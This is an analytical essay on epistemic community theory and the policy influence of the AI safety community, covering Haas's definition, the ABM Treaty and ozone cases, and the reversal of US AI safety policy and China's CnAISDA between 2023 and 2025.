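# Epistemic community theory and the policy influence of AI safety

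## What an epistemic community is

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share a view of what causes a problem and what should be done about it, and whose knowledge governments rely on when they are uncertain. The concept belongs to the study of international relations, and its standard definition comes from *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Scholars have since applied the concept to European integration, climate policy and the response to AIDS in Africa, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013).

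Haas was arguing against theories that took a state's interests as known. On a question such as the ozone layer, a minister may not know the country's interest until someone explains what is happening in the stratosphere and how a given measure would affect it. Whoever explains this has a kind of power, even without political authority or military force.

The AI safety community is a new candidate for the label. AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them and, at the extreme, human extinction. The community consists of the researchers, funders, advocates and officials who work on those risks. For years it was small and had little political standing. Then in 2023 the British government convened an international summit on the subject and founded an institute to test advanced models. Officials may have found the arguments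 convincing, but people in the field also had colleagues and funders in common, and some of them obtained advisory posts. Beliefs, networks of people and institutional access are all possible channels of influence. It matters which of them shaped policy, because a policy based on an argument ought to change when the argument fails, while one that depends on who holds an advisory post may change with the next minister, whatever the evidence.

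### The four shared features

Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals who have "recognized expertise and competence" in some field and can speak with authority on what policymakers need to know about it. Members may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists, work across borders, or hold formal meetings. They must have four things in common.

Principled beliefs are values that give an epistemic community's members a reason to act. In AI safety, an example would be the belief that preventing a catastrophe for humanity justifies slowing down a profitable technology.

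The members of an epistemic community share causal beliefs about which practices produce a problem and, based on that analysis, which policies would change the outcome. An AI safety researcher might hold that because developers train their systems instead of writing out every rule by hand, training can instil aims nobody intended, and that the danger grows with the system's abilities. If so, a government could lower the risk by requiring tests before release. Someone who shared the researcher's values but thought this causal account was wrong would have no reason to back that requirement.

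The third feature is shared notions of validity, meaning that members agree on how to weigh evidence and when to accept a claim as knowledge. In AI safety, they might have to agree on how much a laboratory test proves if a model deceives its examiners under artificial conditions, or on whether a careful argument about systems that do not yet exist counts as evidence.

These criteria are internal to the group. Haas disagreed here with his father, the political scientist Ernst Haas, whose version of the concept required tests of reality that people outside the community also accept. The elder Haas wanted to show that world politics was becoming more rational over time, which requires a common standard. The younger Haas was more sceptical, and thought outsiders may agree that the experts have standards without being able to identify or apply them. An epistemic community can therefore be wrong.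 Haas treats knowledge as accepted belief, which may or may not be correct, and he studies the influence of advice, whatever its quality. Calling AI safety an epistemic community would not imply that any of its forecasts are correct.

The last feature is a common policy enterprise, which is a set of practices that members direct at a set of problems, presumably because they think doing so will improve human welfare. In AI safety, these practices would be designing tests for dangerous capabilities and drafting rules that require companies to report accidents.

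Haas recommends slow documentary work to identify a community's members. The researcher reads early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches and biographies, conducts interviews, and looks for names that recur on lists of delegates. In disciplines that use equations, the researcher can also compare models to see whether the key variables match. Cross reports a complaint by the political scientist Claire Dunlop that the definition does not specify which of its four features does most to explain what a community wants.

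### Where the idea came from

The earliest forerunner of the concept is Ludwik Fleck's "thought collective". In a 1935 book on the origins of scientific facts, Fleck argued that knowledge belongs to groups with a common style of thinking. Thomas Kuhn made a related idea, the paradigm, famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's broad sense, a paradigm is all the beliefs, values and techniques that the members of a scientific community share, and it governs a group of practitioners more than a subject matter. Haas acknowledges both Fleck and Kuhn, though he says only that his notion "somewhat resembles" theirs.

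According to Cross, the phrase first appeared in 1968, in the work of the sociologist Burkart Holzner. *Introduction: The Dynamics of Epistemic Communities* quotes a later definition by Holzner and John Marx, who described epistemic communities as working communities that put epistemic criteria above other interests. Faith in the scientific method held such a community together. Haas found this too loose, since people can share that faith and still interpret the same ambiguous data in opposite ways. In his definition, members agree on particular truths as well as on how to look for them.

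Scholars disagree somewhat about who brought the term into international relations. Cross credits Ernst Haas. Adler and Sikkink, in *What Made John Ruggie's World Transformation Theory and Practice Hang Together*, credit Ruggie, a student of Ernst Haas, with presenting the term in a 1975 special issue that the two men edited together. Adler and Sikkink's essay is a memorial to Ruggie, but the dates favour their account, because the Ernst Haas book that Cross cites came out two years after the special issue.

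Ruggie's concept of an epistemic community differs from the later definition. In *International Responses to Technology*, his contribution to the 1975 issue, Ruggie (1975) distinguished three levels at which states build common institutions: formal organisations, agreed rules and expectations, and the "purely cognitive" level of the epistemic community. He described an epistemic community as a set of roles that grow up around an episteme, Michel Foucault's term for a dominant way of seeing social reality. Ruggie's leading example, which does not require expertise, was the people who represent their states abroad. They share a rule that states should avoid collective arrangements whenever they can get what they want alone.

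The 1992 issue narrowed the term. Haas used it for a usually small group of people whom a researcher could name and follow. Adler, who had edited the issue with Haas, and Sikkink describe the change as a move from structure to agents. The contributors examined seven groups of experts. The five that counted as epistemic communities worked on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer and food aid. Haas called the other two only "epistemic-like". These were bank regulators and the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War. The distinction has proved hard to maintain, and Cross, summarising the same issue, counts those economists as an epistemic community without qualification.

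### Interest groups, disciplines and bureaucracies

Many groups try to influence policy, and some of them employ scientists. Haas classifies such groups using two grids, one for beliefs and one for knowledge and interests. Combining the grids gives the following classification.

| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Consensual | Shared |
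| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Consensual | Not shared |
| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

The row for interest groups is the least convincing. Many campaigns rest on a causal account that all their members accept, and an environmental lobby may have taken its account straight from scientists. Haas's argument about behaviour is better. If members of an epistemic community met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they "would withdraw from the policy debate", whereas an interest group would carry on. He also describes a milder case, in which new information starts an internal and often intense debate that leads members to refine their ideas and reach a new consensus.

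Haas illustrates this with M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, which separates the cetologists, who study whales, from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalist coalition that lobbied on the issue. The study shows three groups with different motives, but it doesn't show experts withdrawing. A more relevant example is the atmospheric scientists employed by companies. Haas notes that they kept to their scientific beliefs against their employers' immediate economic needs, which is evidence of independence but not of withdrawal.

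The third feature also weakens the test. If a community uses its own criteria to decide what counts as knowledge, it also uses them to decide what counts as an anomaly, so it could pass the test by never recognising one. It is even harder to say which observation should make AI safety experts withdraw from the policy debate, because the field's gravest predictions concern events that have not happened.

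Disciplines fail to qualify for a different reason. Economists share methods and a body of accepted knowledge but not a cause, and their ethical standards come from a professional code. Keynesians could form an epistemic community within economics, because they apply a shared theory to a definite set of projects that they believe in. By the same reasoning, machine learning as a whole is a discipline, and AI safety could at most be an epistemic community that draws on it. Epistemic communities often ally with members of disciplines. In the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, for example, several groups of natural scientists worked with the ecological epistemic community while sharing only some of its beliefs.

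Bureaucracies act largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community often work inside them, and Haas expects them to use the influence that a good post gives them. Unlike other officials, they should hold convictions that outweigh the pressures of the office, including the temptation to tell superiors what they want to hear. An official's job title therefore doesn't show whether they are a member, so one has to look at what they argued for before taking the job and after leaving it.

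### What makes a community and what gives it influence

The four features define who belongs to an epistemic community, but a group could have all four and still have no influence. Its influence depends on conditions largely outside the group, and Haas puts the most weight on uncertainty among decision makers.

He follows the political scientist Alexander George in defining uncertainty as having to choose without adequate information about the situation, or without the general knowledge needed to judge where each course of action leads. Decision makers in this position need an interpretation of how a physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it, which an epistemic community can offer. More data or guesses about a rival state's intentions are not enough. Decision makers do not always notice that they need this help. Often it takes a crisis to break their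 habits, though a scientific finding reported in the newspapers can have the same effect.

The other condition is access to decision-makers. Experts gain it through training, prestige and a reputation for expertise, and keep it through places on advisory and regulatory bodies. In a later article, *Policy Knowledge*, Haas (2001) names a reputation for impartial expertise as the major power resource of epistemic communities. He adds that the spread of their ideas depends on whether they can persuade others and keep their influence in the institutions that matter. David Toke and Ronald Krebs, two critics whom Cross discusses, object that studies of epistemic communities too often take this access for granted.

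Haas does not state the theory as a formula, but it can be reconstructed as three joint conditions: experts need shared beliefs, a network to carry them and access to those in power. His own list of the main dynamics is "uncertainty, interpretation, and institutionalization", where institutionalization means that a community's views become part of agencies, rules or routines. The three conditions appear in different parts of his article. He writes that ideas "would be sterile without carriers", which ties beliefs to networks. Some pages later he says that putting expert consensus to use depends on whether the group can gain and exercise bureaucratic power, which ties networks to access. He does not claim that the three conditions together are sufficient, and they leave out uncertainty because it is a state of the decision makers, not the experts.

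The word "recognized" raises a further difficulty. Somebody has to recognise the expertise, and Haas says that members gain access to the political system through their reputation with society or with elite decision makers. A group that no official respects would thus lack access and would also struggle to meet the definition. Recognition therefore helps define an epistemic community and also helps explain its influence, which makes the channels of influence harder to measure separately.

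## The view that expert networks change policy

Theories of international politics are better at explaining why a powerful state gets its way than at explaining what it wants. The United States' status as a superpower in 1972, for example, does not explain why it wanted to limit missile defences, when one might expect a country to want all the defences it could afford. Haas built his theory to fill this gap. He complains that structural theorists, who derive a state's behaviour from its position among other states, say little about the content of the policies on which states agree. He thinks experts often supply that content.

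He accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. He also reports that earlier studies found science advisers had slight and passing effects at best, and that governments guarded their autonomy over technical questions as closely as over security. So the theory has to identify when experts have larger or more lasting effects.

### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's mechanism starts with governments' demand for advice. Governments had taken on subjects that few politicians understood, so they hired experts. Around 1950 the world had 70 independent countries with 850 ministries, and by 1975 it had 140 countries with 2,500. The American federal government employed about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,000 in 1983.

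Uncertainty matters so much to the argument because hiring experts does not oblige anyone to listen to them. Politicians normally judge a proposal by who will support it and who will lose from it, but they can't work this out if nobody knows what the proposal would do. Established routines also fail. Haas mentions a Norwegian ministry that applied its safety rules for tankers to offshore oil rigs in the 1970s.

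The experts then interpret the problem, which includes working out who would gain or lose from a measure. They also narrow the options that officials consider. Haas draws here on Herbert Simon's argument that organisations look for an option that is good enough and seldom search for the best one. If an official will consider only three or four options, whoever chooses those options has a large influence on the decision.

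The state then redefines its interests. Experts may tell a government directly what its interests are, or they may point out features of the problem from which officials infer them. A government that saw a chemical as a profitable export may come to see it as a cause of skin cancer among its voters. It may then press other governments to act, so experts who influence one government can affect policy in many countries.

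Haas concedes that officials sometimes consult experts to gain support for a policy they have already chosen, or to have somebody to blame if it fails. He replies that these experts may still move policy towards goals the officials never had in mind. That is plausible, but from the outside, a government that experts have persuaded looks much like one that chose experts who already agreed with it. Researchers can only tell them apart if they know what officials wanted before receiving the advice, which is one reason Haas asks them to study the period before a community became active.

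The last step is institutionalization, which allows cooperation to continue even after the balance of power that first made it possible has changed. Haas expects a group that has reached this stage to keep its influence until a later crisis casts doubt on its advice. He also says that the network gives members moral support for unpopular beliefs and discourages them from recanting. This is in tension with his claim that members would leave the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs, since the ties that help a community survive also make it harder for members to admit a mistake.

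Expert consensus does not always produce cooperation. Haas cites studies in which the United States reacted differently from Britain, and from Canada, to the same evidence about pesticides. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, new knowledge suggested that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the talks collapsed. Haas concludes that experts bring states together only when the experts' causal beliefs imply a need for cooperation. If he is right, what experts believe matters as well as their standing. However, the governments in the commodity talks might have noticed the lack of gains without any experts.

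### Four stages of policy evolution

Emanuel Adler and Haas closed the 1992 issue with an essay, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), which recasts the mechanism as an evolutionary process with four stages. New policy ideas appear (innovation), spread (diffusion), survive or fail in political competition (selection), and then last for a time (persistence).

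During innovation, experts frame the problem and propose what to do about it. This stage depends mainly on their beliefs, because they have to offer something governments have not already thought of. Diffusion, the spread of the proposal to other experts, officials and countries, relies mainly on networks of colleagues who meet at conferences, exchange papers and visit one another's institutes.

Selection is when a government adopts the idea. Adler and Haas call epistemic communities catalysts at this stage, a modest claim, since it implies that they speed up a process that also depends on others. Access matters most here. An adviser in the right office can give a president a proposal when one is needed, but the president also has to win an election and satisfy a legislature. Persistence depends on institutions, and Adler and Haas write that a community's influence lasts mainly through those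 it helped to create and supplied with its view of the world.

The match between stages and channels is only approximate. Networks also help with innovation, since people rarely develop a new doctrine alone, and beliefs still matter to diffusion. Haas cites the sociologist Diana Crane, who found in a study of international scientific associations that members' shared causal beliefs affected outcomes more than the organisations through which they worked. He contrasts her finding with research on informal alliances between officials of different governments, which had not shown that such contacts had any effect of their own. Both results suggest that a network without shared beliefs achieves little, but they don't show what the beliefs would have achieved without the network. Haas also says that a community's influence and its ideas may reinforce each other.

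Evolution is also a risky metaphor for politics because in politics, unlike in biology, particular people choose which variants survive and have reasons for their choices. Haas acknowledges that anyone who applies natural selection to ideas must name the agents or mechanisms that select them. The two best-known cases in the 1992 issue are useful partly because historians know a good deal about who those agents were.

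### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. Neither could defend its whole territory under these limits, so the treaty committed two enemies to remaining vulnerable to each other. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces that idea to a group of American experts.

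The group formed in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force, and around Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It included strategists such as Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter and the economist Thomas Schelling, and scientists who had advised the government on weapons, including the engineer Jerome Wiesner and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. In 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a summer study on arms control that led to *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by Schelling and Morton Halperin. They treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. The aim was to make war less likely, and less destructive if it came, whether or not the number of weapons fell.

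Their view of missile defence came from reasoning about who gains by shooting first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack could destroy 900 of them on the ground. A defence that can stop 100 missiles is of little use to a country that waits, because 900 would still get through. If that country strikes first, the same defence might stop all 100 missiles its enemy has left. Defences therefore give both sides a reason to attack early in a crisis and to fear that the other will. In calmer times, each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles.

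Adler describes an extreme form of Haas's uncertainty. He emphasizes that no nuclear war had taken place, so leaders' expectations about one depended on abstract models that no one could check against experience, and the people who built the models had unusual influence over what leaders thought possible.

The experts reached the government mostly by joining it. Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961, and Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, went to work for the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, filled senior posts at the Pentagon with RAND analysts. Also in 1961, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent office in Washington.

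Experts had excellent access to President Johnson and still lost an important decision. In January 1967 he met all the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors. Herbert York, who was there, wrote in *Race to Oblivion* (1970) that none of them favoured deploying a defence against a Soviet attack. That September McNamara explained in a speech why such a defence would only speed up the arms race, and then announced a smaller system, Sentinel, which he justified by the threat from China. Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the military, with an election a year away.

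Soviet officials heard the argument by several routes. At the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defence in 1964. A smaller Soviet-American study group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, began meeting the same year. Its Soviet members included Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. When Johnson and McNamara put the case to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro in June 1967, he rejected the suggestion that defensive weapons could be the problem. But a year later the Soviet government agreed to talks that would cover defences as well as missiles.

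Adler interprets this as the spread of an idea. In his account, a national group developed it, the American government chose it as its basis for negotiation, and an international regime grew out of it. He presents this as evidence against structural realism, the theory that states respond mainly to the distribution of power. The events fit his interpretation, but they also fit a simpler one in which Soviet leaders feared an expensive race against superior American technology, decided to avoid it, and then found the experts' argument convenient.

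The treaty's supporters in the United States did not all accept the experts' reasoning either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that people bring to arms control: disarmament, stability between rivals and advantage over a rival. It argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its makers and supporters could advance all three at once. The experts themselves sought only stability. The historian James Cameron goes further in *The Double Game* (2018), arguing that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon hid their private convictions about the arms race behind the language of strategy when dealing with Congress and the public. If so, the experts gave presidents a respectable way to describe decisions that domestic politics had forced on them. That would still be influence, but it would not be enough to support Adler's claim that the community changed what leaders expected.

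The community was less united than the definition requires. Adler describes it as several factions with common ground against their rivals. By 1969, when Nixon's version of the system came before Congress, Wohlstetter and Donald Brennan, who had both helped found the field, supported missile defence, while Wiesner and other scientists testified against it. The two camps accused each other of bad analysis, so they no longer agreed even on how to weigh evidence. The Senate split fifty to fifty on an amendment to stop the system. Scientists had taken their dispute to the public and to senators, and the difficulty of getting money from Congress, more than any doctrine, may have made Nixon willing to trade the system away.

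The case is strongest on persistence. The treaty set up a joint commission to settle disputes about compliance and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, despite Ronald Reagan's enthusiasm for missile defence in the 1980s. But its survival does not show that negotiators still agreed on its purpose. Cameron notes that the 1972 accords matched Schelling's idea of arms control well, and that by 1985 Schelling thought the whole enterprise had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators had lost sight of strategic stability.

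### The ozone treaty

The other case comes from Haas's own study in the 1992 issue, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. He argues that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers pushed governments to regulate chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs rise intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because each cycle of reactions leaves it free to start another. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

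*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a university teaching document based on Haas's account, lists both scientists and State Department officials as members of the community. Besides Molina and Rowland, the scientists include Ralph Cicerone at Michigan, Michael McElroy and Steve Wofsy at Harvard, Richard Stolarski and Robert Watson at NASA, Paul Crutzen in Germany and Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey. The senior State Department officials include John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty.

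Haas says that the scientists took the lead in gathering information and passing it to governments and manufacturers, and that they helped both draw up policies. He says they also affected the timing and strictness of regulation, sometimes by persuading individuals and sometimes by taking over decision-making channels. Watson coordinated a large international assessment of the science in the mid-1980s, which gave negotiators a common set of findings. In April 1987 modellers from several countries met at Würzburg in West Germany to compare their forecasts, and agreed more closely than many delegates had expected.

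The United States acted first, banning non-essential CFC aerosols in 1978, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a research programme at Duke University. In 1985 governments signed a framework treaty in Vienna that did not limit production. In the negotiations that followed, the Americans proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent, with support from Canada and the Nordic countries, while the European Community wanted little more than a cap on production. West Germany then moved towards the American position, but Britain and France resisted. In September 1987 the parties agreed in Montreal to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Haas thinks the community mattered most through its effect on the American government and on DuPont, the largest producer, because their choices changed the situation for other governments and companies.

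Britain fits this account poorly. Farman and his colleagues, who reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, were British, yet their government was among the most reluctant in Europe to restrict CFCs, so domestic scientific evidence did not decide its policy. A defender of Haas can say that Farman lacked the access to policymakers that Watson had in Washington. But that would mean access explains the difference between the two countries, and the beliefs both groups of scientists shared explain very little of it.

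Counting Benedick as a member of the community also makes the claim that it influenced the American negotiating position partly true by definition, because he was in charge of the negotiations. Showing that the science changed American policy would require evidence that Benedick accepted it before he had a professional reason to defend it, or that he took positions his superiors did not want.

Karen Litfin's book *Ozone Discourses* (1994) is the most direct challenge to Haas's account. Litfin denies that scientific consensus produced the treaty, and the chronology supports her. When delegates met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Existing models had not predicted it, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out of their formal discussions. The expedition that tied it firmly to chlorine released its results a few weeks after the signing. The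 models that delegates did use forecast modest ozone losses many decades ahead, and those forecasts did not imply any particular cut. The agreed cut of one half was a compromise between the American and European positions.

Litfin argues that policy depended on how people framed the science. She gives a central role to "knowledge brokers", often mid-level government officials, who translated research into terms that suited a policy. American officials stressed how long CFCs stay in the atmosphere and the danger of waiting for proof, while European officials could read the same assessment as grounds for patience. After Montreal, analysts at the Environmental Protection Agency recast the question as how much chlorine the atmosphere contained, which was easier to calculate than ozone loss and made the case for deeper cuts look simple. The ozone hole also made precaution seem reasonable, although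 delegates had officially set it aside. Litfin's position has something in common with co-production, the claim that societies make their knowledge and their political order together.

Haas answered a general form of this objection in 1992. He grants that social pressures shape technical advice, but denies that they shape all of it in the same way or permanently. Besides the company scientists who stood by their findings on ozone, he mentions C. Everett Koop, an American surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but refused to make a medical case against it, and a Catholic priest whose expertise in carbon dating led him to offer evidence against the authenticity of the Turin shroud. He also expects distortions to diminish over time, or at least to become visible to careful study.

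These examples show that some experts report findings they or their employers dislike. They don't answer Litfin's point, which is about how officials select and present findings. Haas never said that science had to be settled before it could influence a government, and uncertainty is his first condition for that influence, so Litfin's evidence doesn't count against him there. It does weaken the idea that experts supplied a consensus from which the policy followed. The scientists largely agreed that CFCs were dangerous, and that agreement probably explains why governments negotiated at all, but it doesn't explain why they settled on 50 per cent.

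### Experts and political conflict

John Ikenberry's study in the 1992 issue suggests limits to this influence. It examines the British and American economists who helped plan the world economy after the Second World War. Haas calls this a limiting case because it indicates that the experts could agree only on subjects "removed from the political whirl". He concludes more broadly that expert networks influence the form of a policy, while the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow the experts' preferences.

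In the 1940s, Britain and the United States found it much easier to agree on money than on trade. Currency was a technical subject that few voters followed, and John Maynard Keynes for Britain and Harry Dexter White for the United States could work out a common plan, which became the basis of the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944. Trade affected farmers, manufacturers and Britain's preferential tariffs within its empire. Governments negotiated a charter for an international trade organisation, but the American Congress never approved it. Power mattered even in the monetary talks, since the final design was closer to White's plan than to Keynes's and the United States had most of the money.

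Haas classifies these economists as only "epistemic-like", which makes the lesson harder to apply. A critic could fairly object that this protects the theory from a disappointing result, because the group that ran into political limits does not count as a proper epistemic community. Adler's case suggests that proper ones face the same limits. The arms control experts developed their doctrine around 1960, before missile defence became a major public issue. When it became one in 1967, a president overruled the unanimous judgement of his scientific advisers. Their view prevailed five years later, after building the defences had become politically harder.

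Ozone fits this pattern less well, because by 1987 the issue was public and companies had a great deal at stake, yet governments agreed to deep cuts. The case may be unusual partly because, as Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the problem lent itself to a mainly technological solution, which put companies at the centre of events. Political conflict is easier to overcome when the firms that have to change can sell a substitute. Cross would also look for an explanation within the expert group, because she holds that a community's influence comes in degrees and depends partly on its internal dynamics.

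### The lesson for military AI

In a 2019 article, *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas returned to Adler's case of nuclear weapons. Many observers at the time expected an arms race in military AI and doubted that anyone could restrain it, so Maas examined whether similar pessimism had been justified for nuclear weapons. He argued that norms can slow the spread of a weapon or counter it once states build them into institutions, and that organised epistemic communities can be effective catalysts for arms control. He also argued that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that arise when the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw, so a promise to keep these systems under meaningful human control is largely inadequate.

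The account of expert influence is attractive because the arms controllers began in much the same position as people who worry about advanced AI. They were few, they reasoned from models about a catastrophe that had never happened, and many officials found their central idea perverse. The case shows that such a group can end up supplying the terms of a treaty between hostile powers, but not how often that happens, because scholars chose to study the ABM Treaty because it exists and rarely study expert groups whose proposed treaties failed.

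Maas himself says that the two technologies differ in key ways. Verification is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Missile defence needs large radars that take years to build and are visible from space, so each side could check the other's compliance with its own satellites. Satellites cannot detect a change to a drone's software. Governments could verify the arms control experts' policy with equipment they already owned, but experts on military AI would have to invent a means of inspection as well as argue for their policy.

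## The view that state power and company interests set the limits

The arms control experts failed to persuade President Johnson in 1967 and got their treaty in 1972, after missile defences had become politically harder to build. A sceptic could conclude that their advice mattered only once powerful people wanted what the experts recommended.

This conclusion fits realism, the school of international relations that treats states as competitors with no government above them. Realists can accept that experts are honest and correct. Stephen Krasner's article *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argued that states may all gain from cooperating but still fight over which arrangement to adopt, and that the stronger state usually gets the one it prefers. For example, engineers can explain that two radio stations on the same frequency will interfere with each other, but this knowledge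 doesn't determine which country gets the frequency.

Haas accepts that power limits experts' influence, but sceptics say that expert advice matters only where powerful actors already want what it recommends. This claim can easily become impossible to refute, because whenever experts succeed, sceptics can say that the powerful wanted the outcome all along. A fair test needs evidence of what powerful actors wanted before the experts gave their advice, or a case in which experts obtained something that went against the interests of a strong state or a large company.

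### Kalish's argument

In *Existential Risk*, a William & Mary thesis, Kalish (2025) uses epistemic community theory to examine why a transnational coalition of AI safety researchers, scientists and advocates failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China. Comparing the two countries between 2015 and 2024, he argues that the community had many of the attributes in Haas's definition, but that competition between the great powers limited what it could achieve.

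In the American case, the Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed emphasis on deploying AI for strategic advantage pushed it aside. In the Chinese case, the state backed ethical principles for AI and experts took part in its institutions, but policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that states can sideline even a strong expert community whose agenda conflicts with their ideas of power and technological dominance.

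The causes he lists are more varied than his conclusion suggests. Competition between great powers explains why a government would want to deploy AI quickly, but not partisan division in Washington. The Chinese Communist Party would probably want chatbots to avoid forbidden opinions even without foreign rivals. The two cases therefore support the broad claim that governments' own priorities limited the experts better than the narrower claim that rivalry between the two countries did.

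### The American order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. His administration also founded the US AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced models. On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, President Trump revoked the order, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* recounts. Three days later he signed an order that made it American policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance".

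The next month, governments met in Paris for an AI summit, a successor to the one Britain had hosted in 2023. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) treat the speech as part of a clear shift in Washington's focus from AI's risks to its opportunities. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

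The speech supports Kalish's argument better than the refusal does. Britain still funded its own safety institute, and it complained that the declaration dealt inadequately with national security. The declaration was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so safety experts lost little when two governments rejected it. Interest in catastrophic risk was also falling in countries outside the superpower contest. France and India had announced their own institutes in January, and according to Singer and colleagues, neither country discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

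Rivalry with China cannot by itself explain the American reversal, because it was already intense when Biden signed his order. His administration had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, in October 2022. The party in power changed in January 2025, and the Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation. At most, rivalry gave supporters of deregulation a persuasive argument for something they already wanted. The shock caused by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that showed how close China had come to the American leaders, can't have prompted the repeal, so it doesn't support Kalish's case. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, six months after his party had announced the decision.

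The order was also easy to undo, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while repealing a law takes a vote in Congress. In Haas's terms, the experts' views had reached an official document but had not been institutionalized much. A realist could reply that Congress passed no law because powerful interests opposed one. That is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from foreign rivalry to domestic politics.

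The safety institute outlasted the order, although its founding director resigned soon after the change of president. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept many of its core functions. The government had also promised $11 million to an international network of such institutes, including $3.8 million through the foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. China Focus reports that the network had also dropped "safety" from its name by December. The institute's new name reflects the new administration's priorities, but its continued work fits Haas's expectation that institutions outlast the political conditions in which governments create them.

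### The Chinese association

Chinese experts meanwhile gained an institute of their own, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It first appeared publicly at a side event of the Paris summit, and its representatives described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

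The people behind it were unusually well connected. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, had received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that advanced AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. All three work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, belongs to a national committee on AI governance and has briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risk of extinction.

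Technical experts in China had worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Chinese scientists then signed international statements on extreme risks alongside Western colleagues. When Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in late 2023, some of these experts wanted a Chinese counterpart, and several said so on a panel at a Beijing conference in June 2024. The next month the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute, and people set up websites claiming to represent one.

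The government did not have to choose between them, because CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies. Singer and colleagues could not identify any separate staff, research teams or budget for it, while Britain founded its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some member institutions test models, but the association does not appear set up to do so. Its website seems to exist only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. One surprising member is a centre for industrial development with little connection to AI. It may be there to balance the safety experts.

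Singer and colleagues think the government supported the association mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. If they are right, the association's case is the best evidence for the power account. The founders shared a concern about catastrophe and had about as much access to Chinese leaders as outside experts can expect. The government gave them a platform for speaking to foreigners but no authority over Chinese companies. Their beliefs and network had not changed, so the government must have set the limit on their influence.

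But the government may have taken some of their advice in other ways. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed domestic safety commitments similar to the ones companies had made at an international summit in Seoul. Singer and colleagues regard the commitments as a victory for the safety experts, though it remained unclear whether the association could change domestic policy. The leaders might also have become worried about AI without the association's help.

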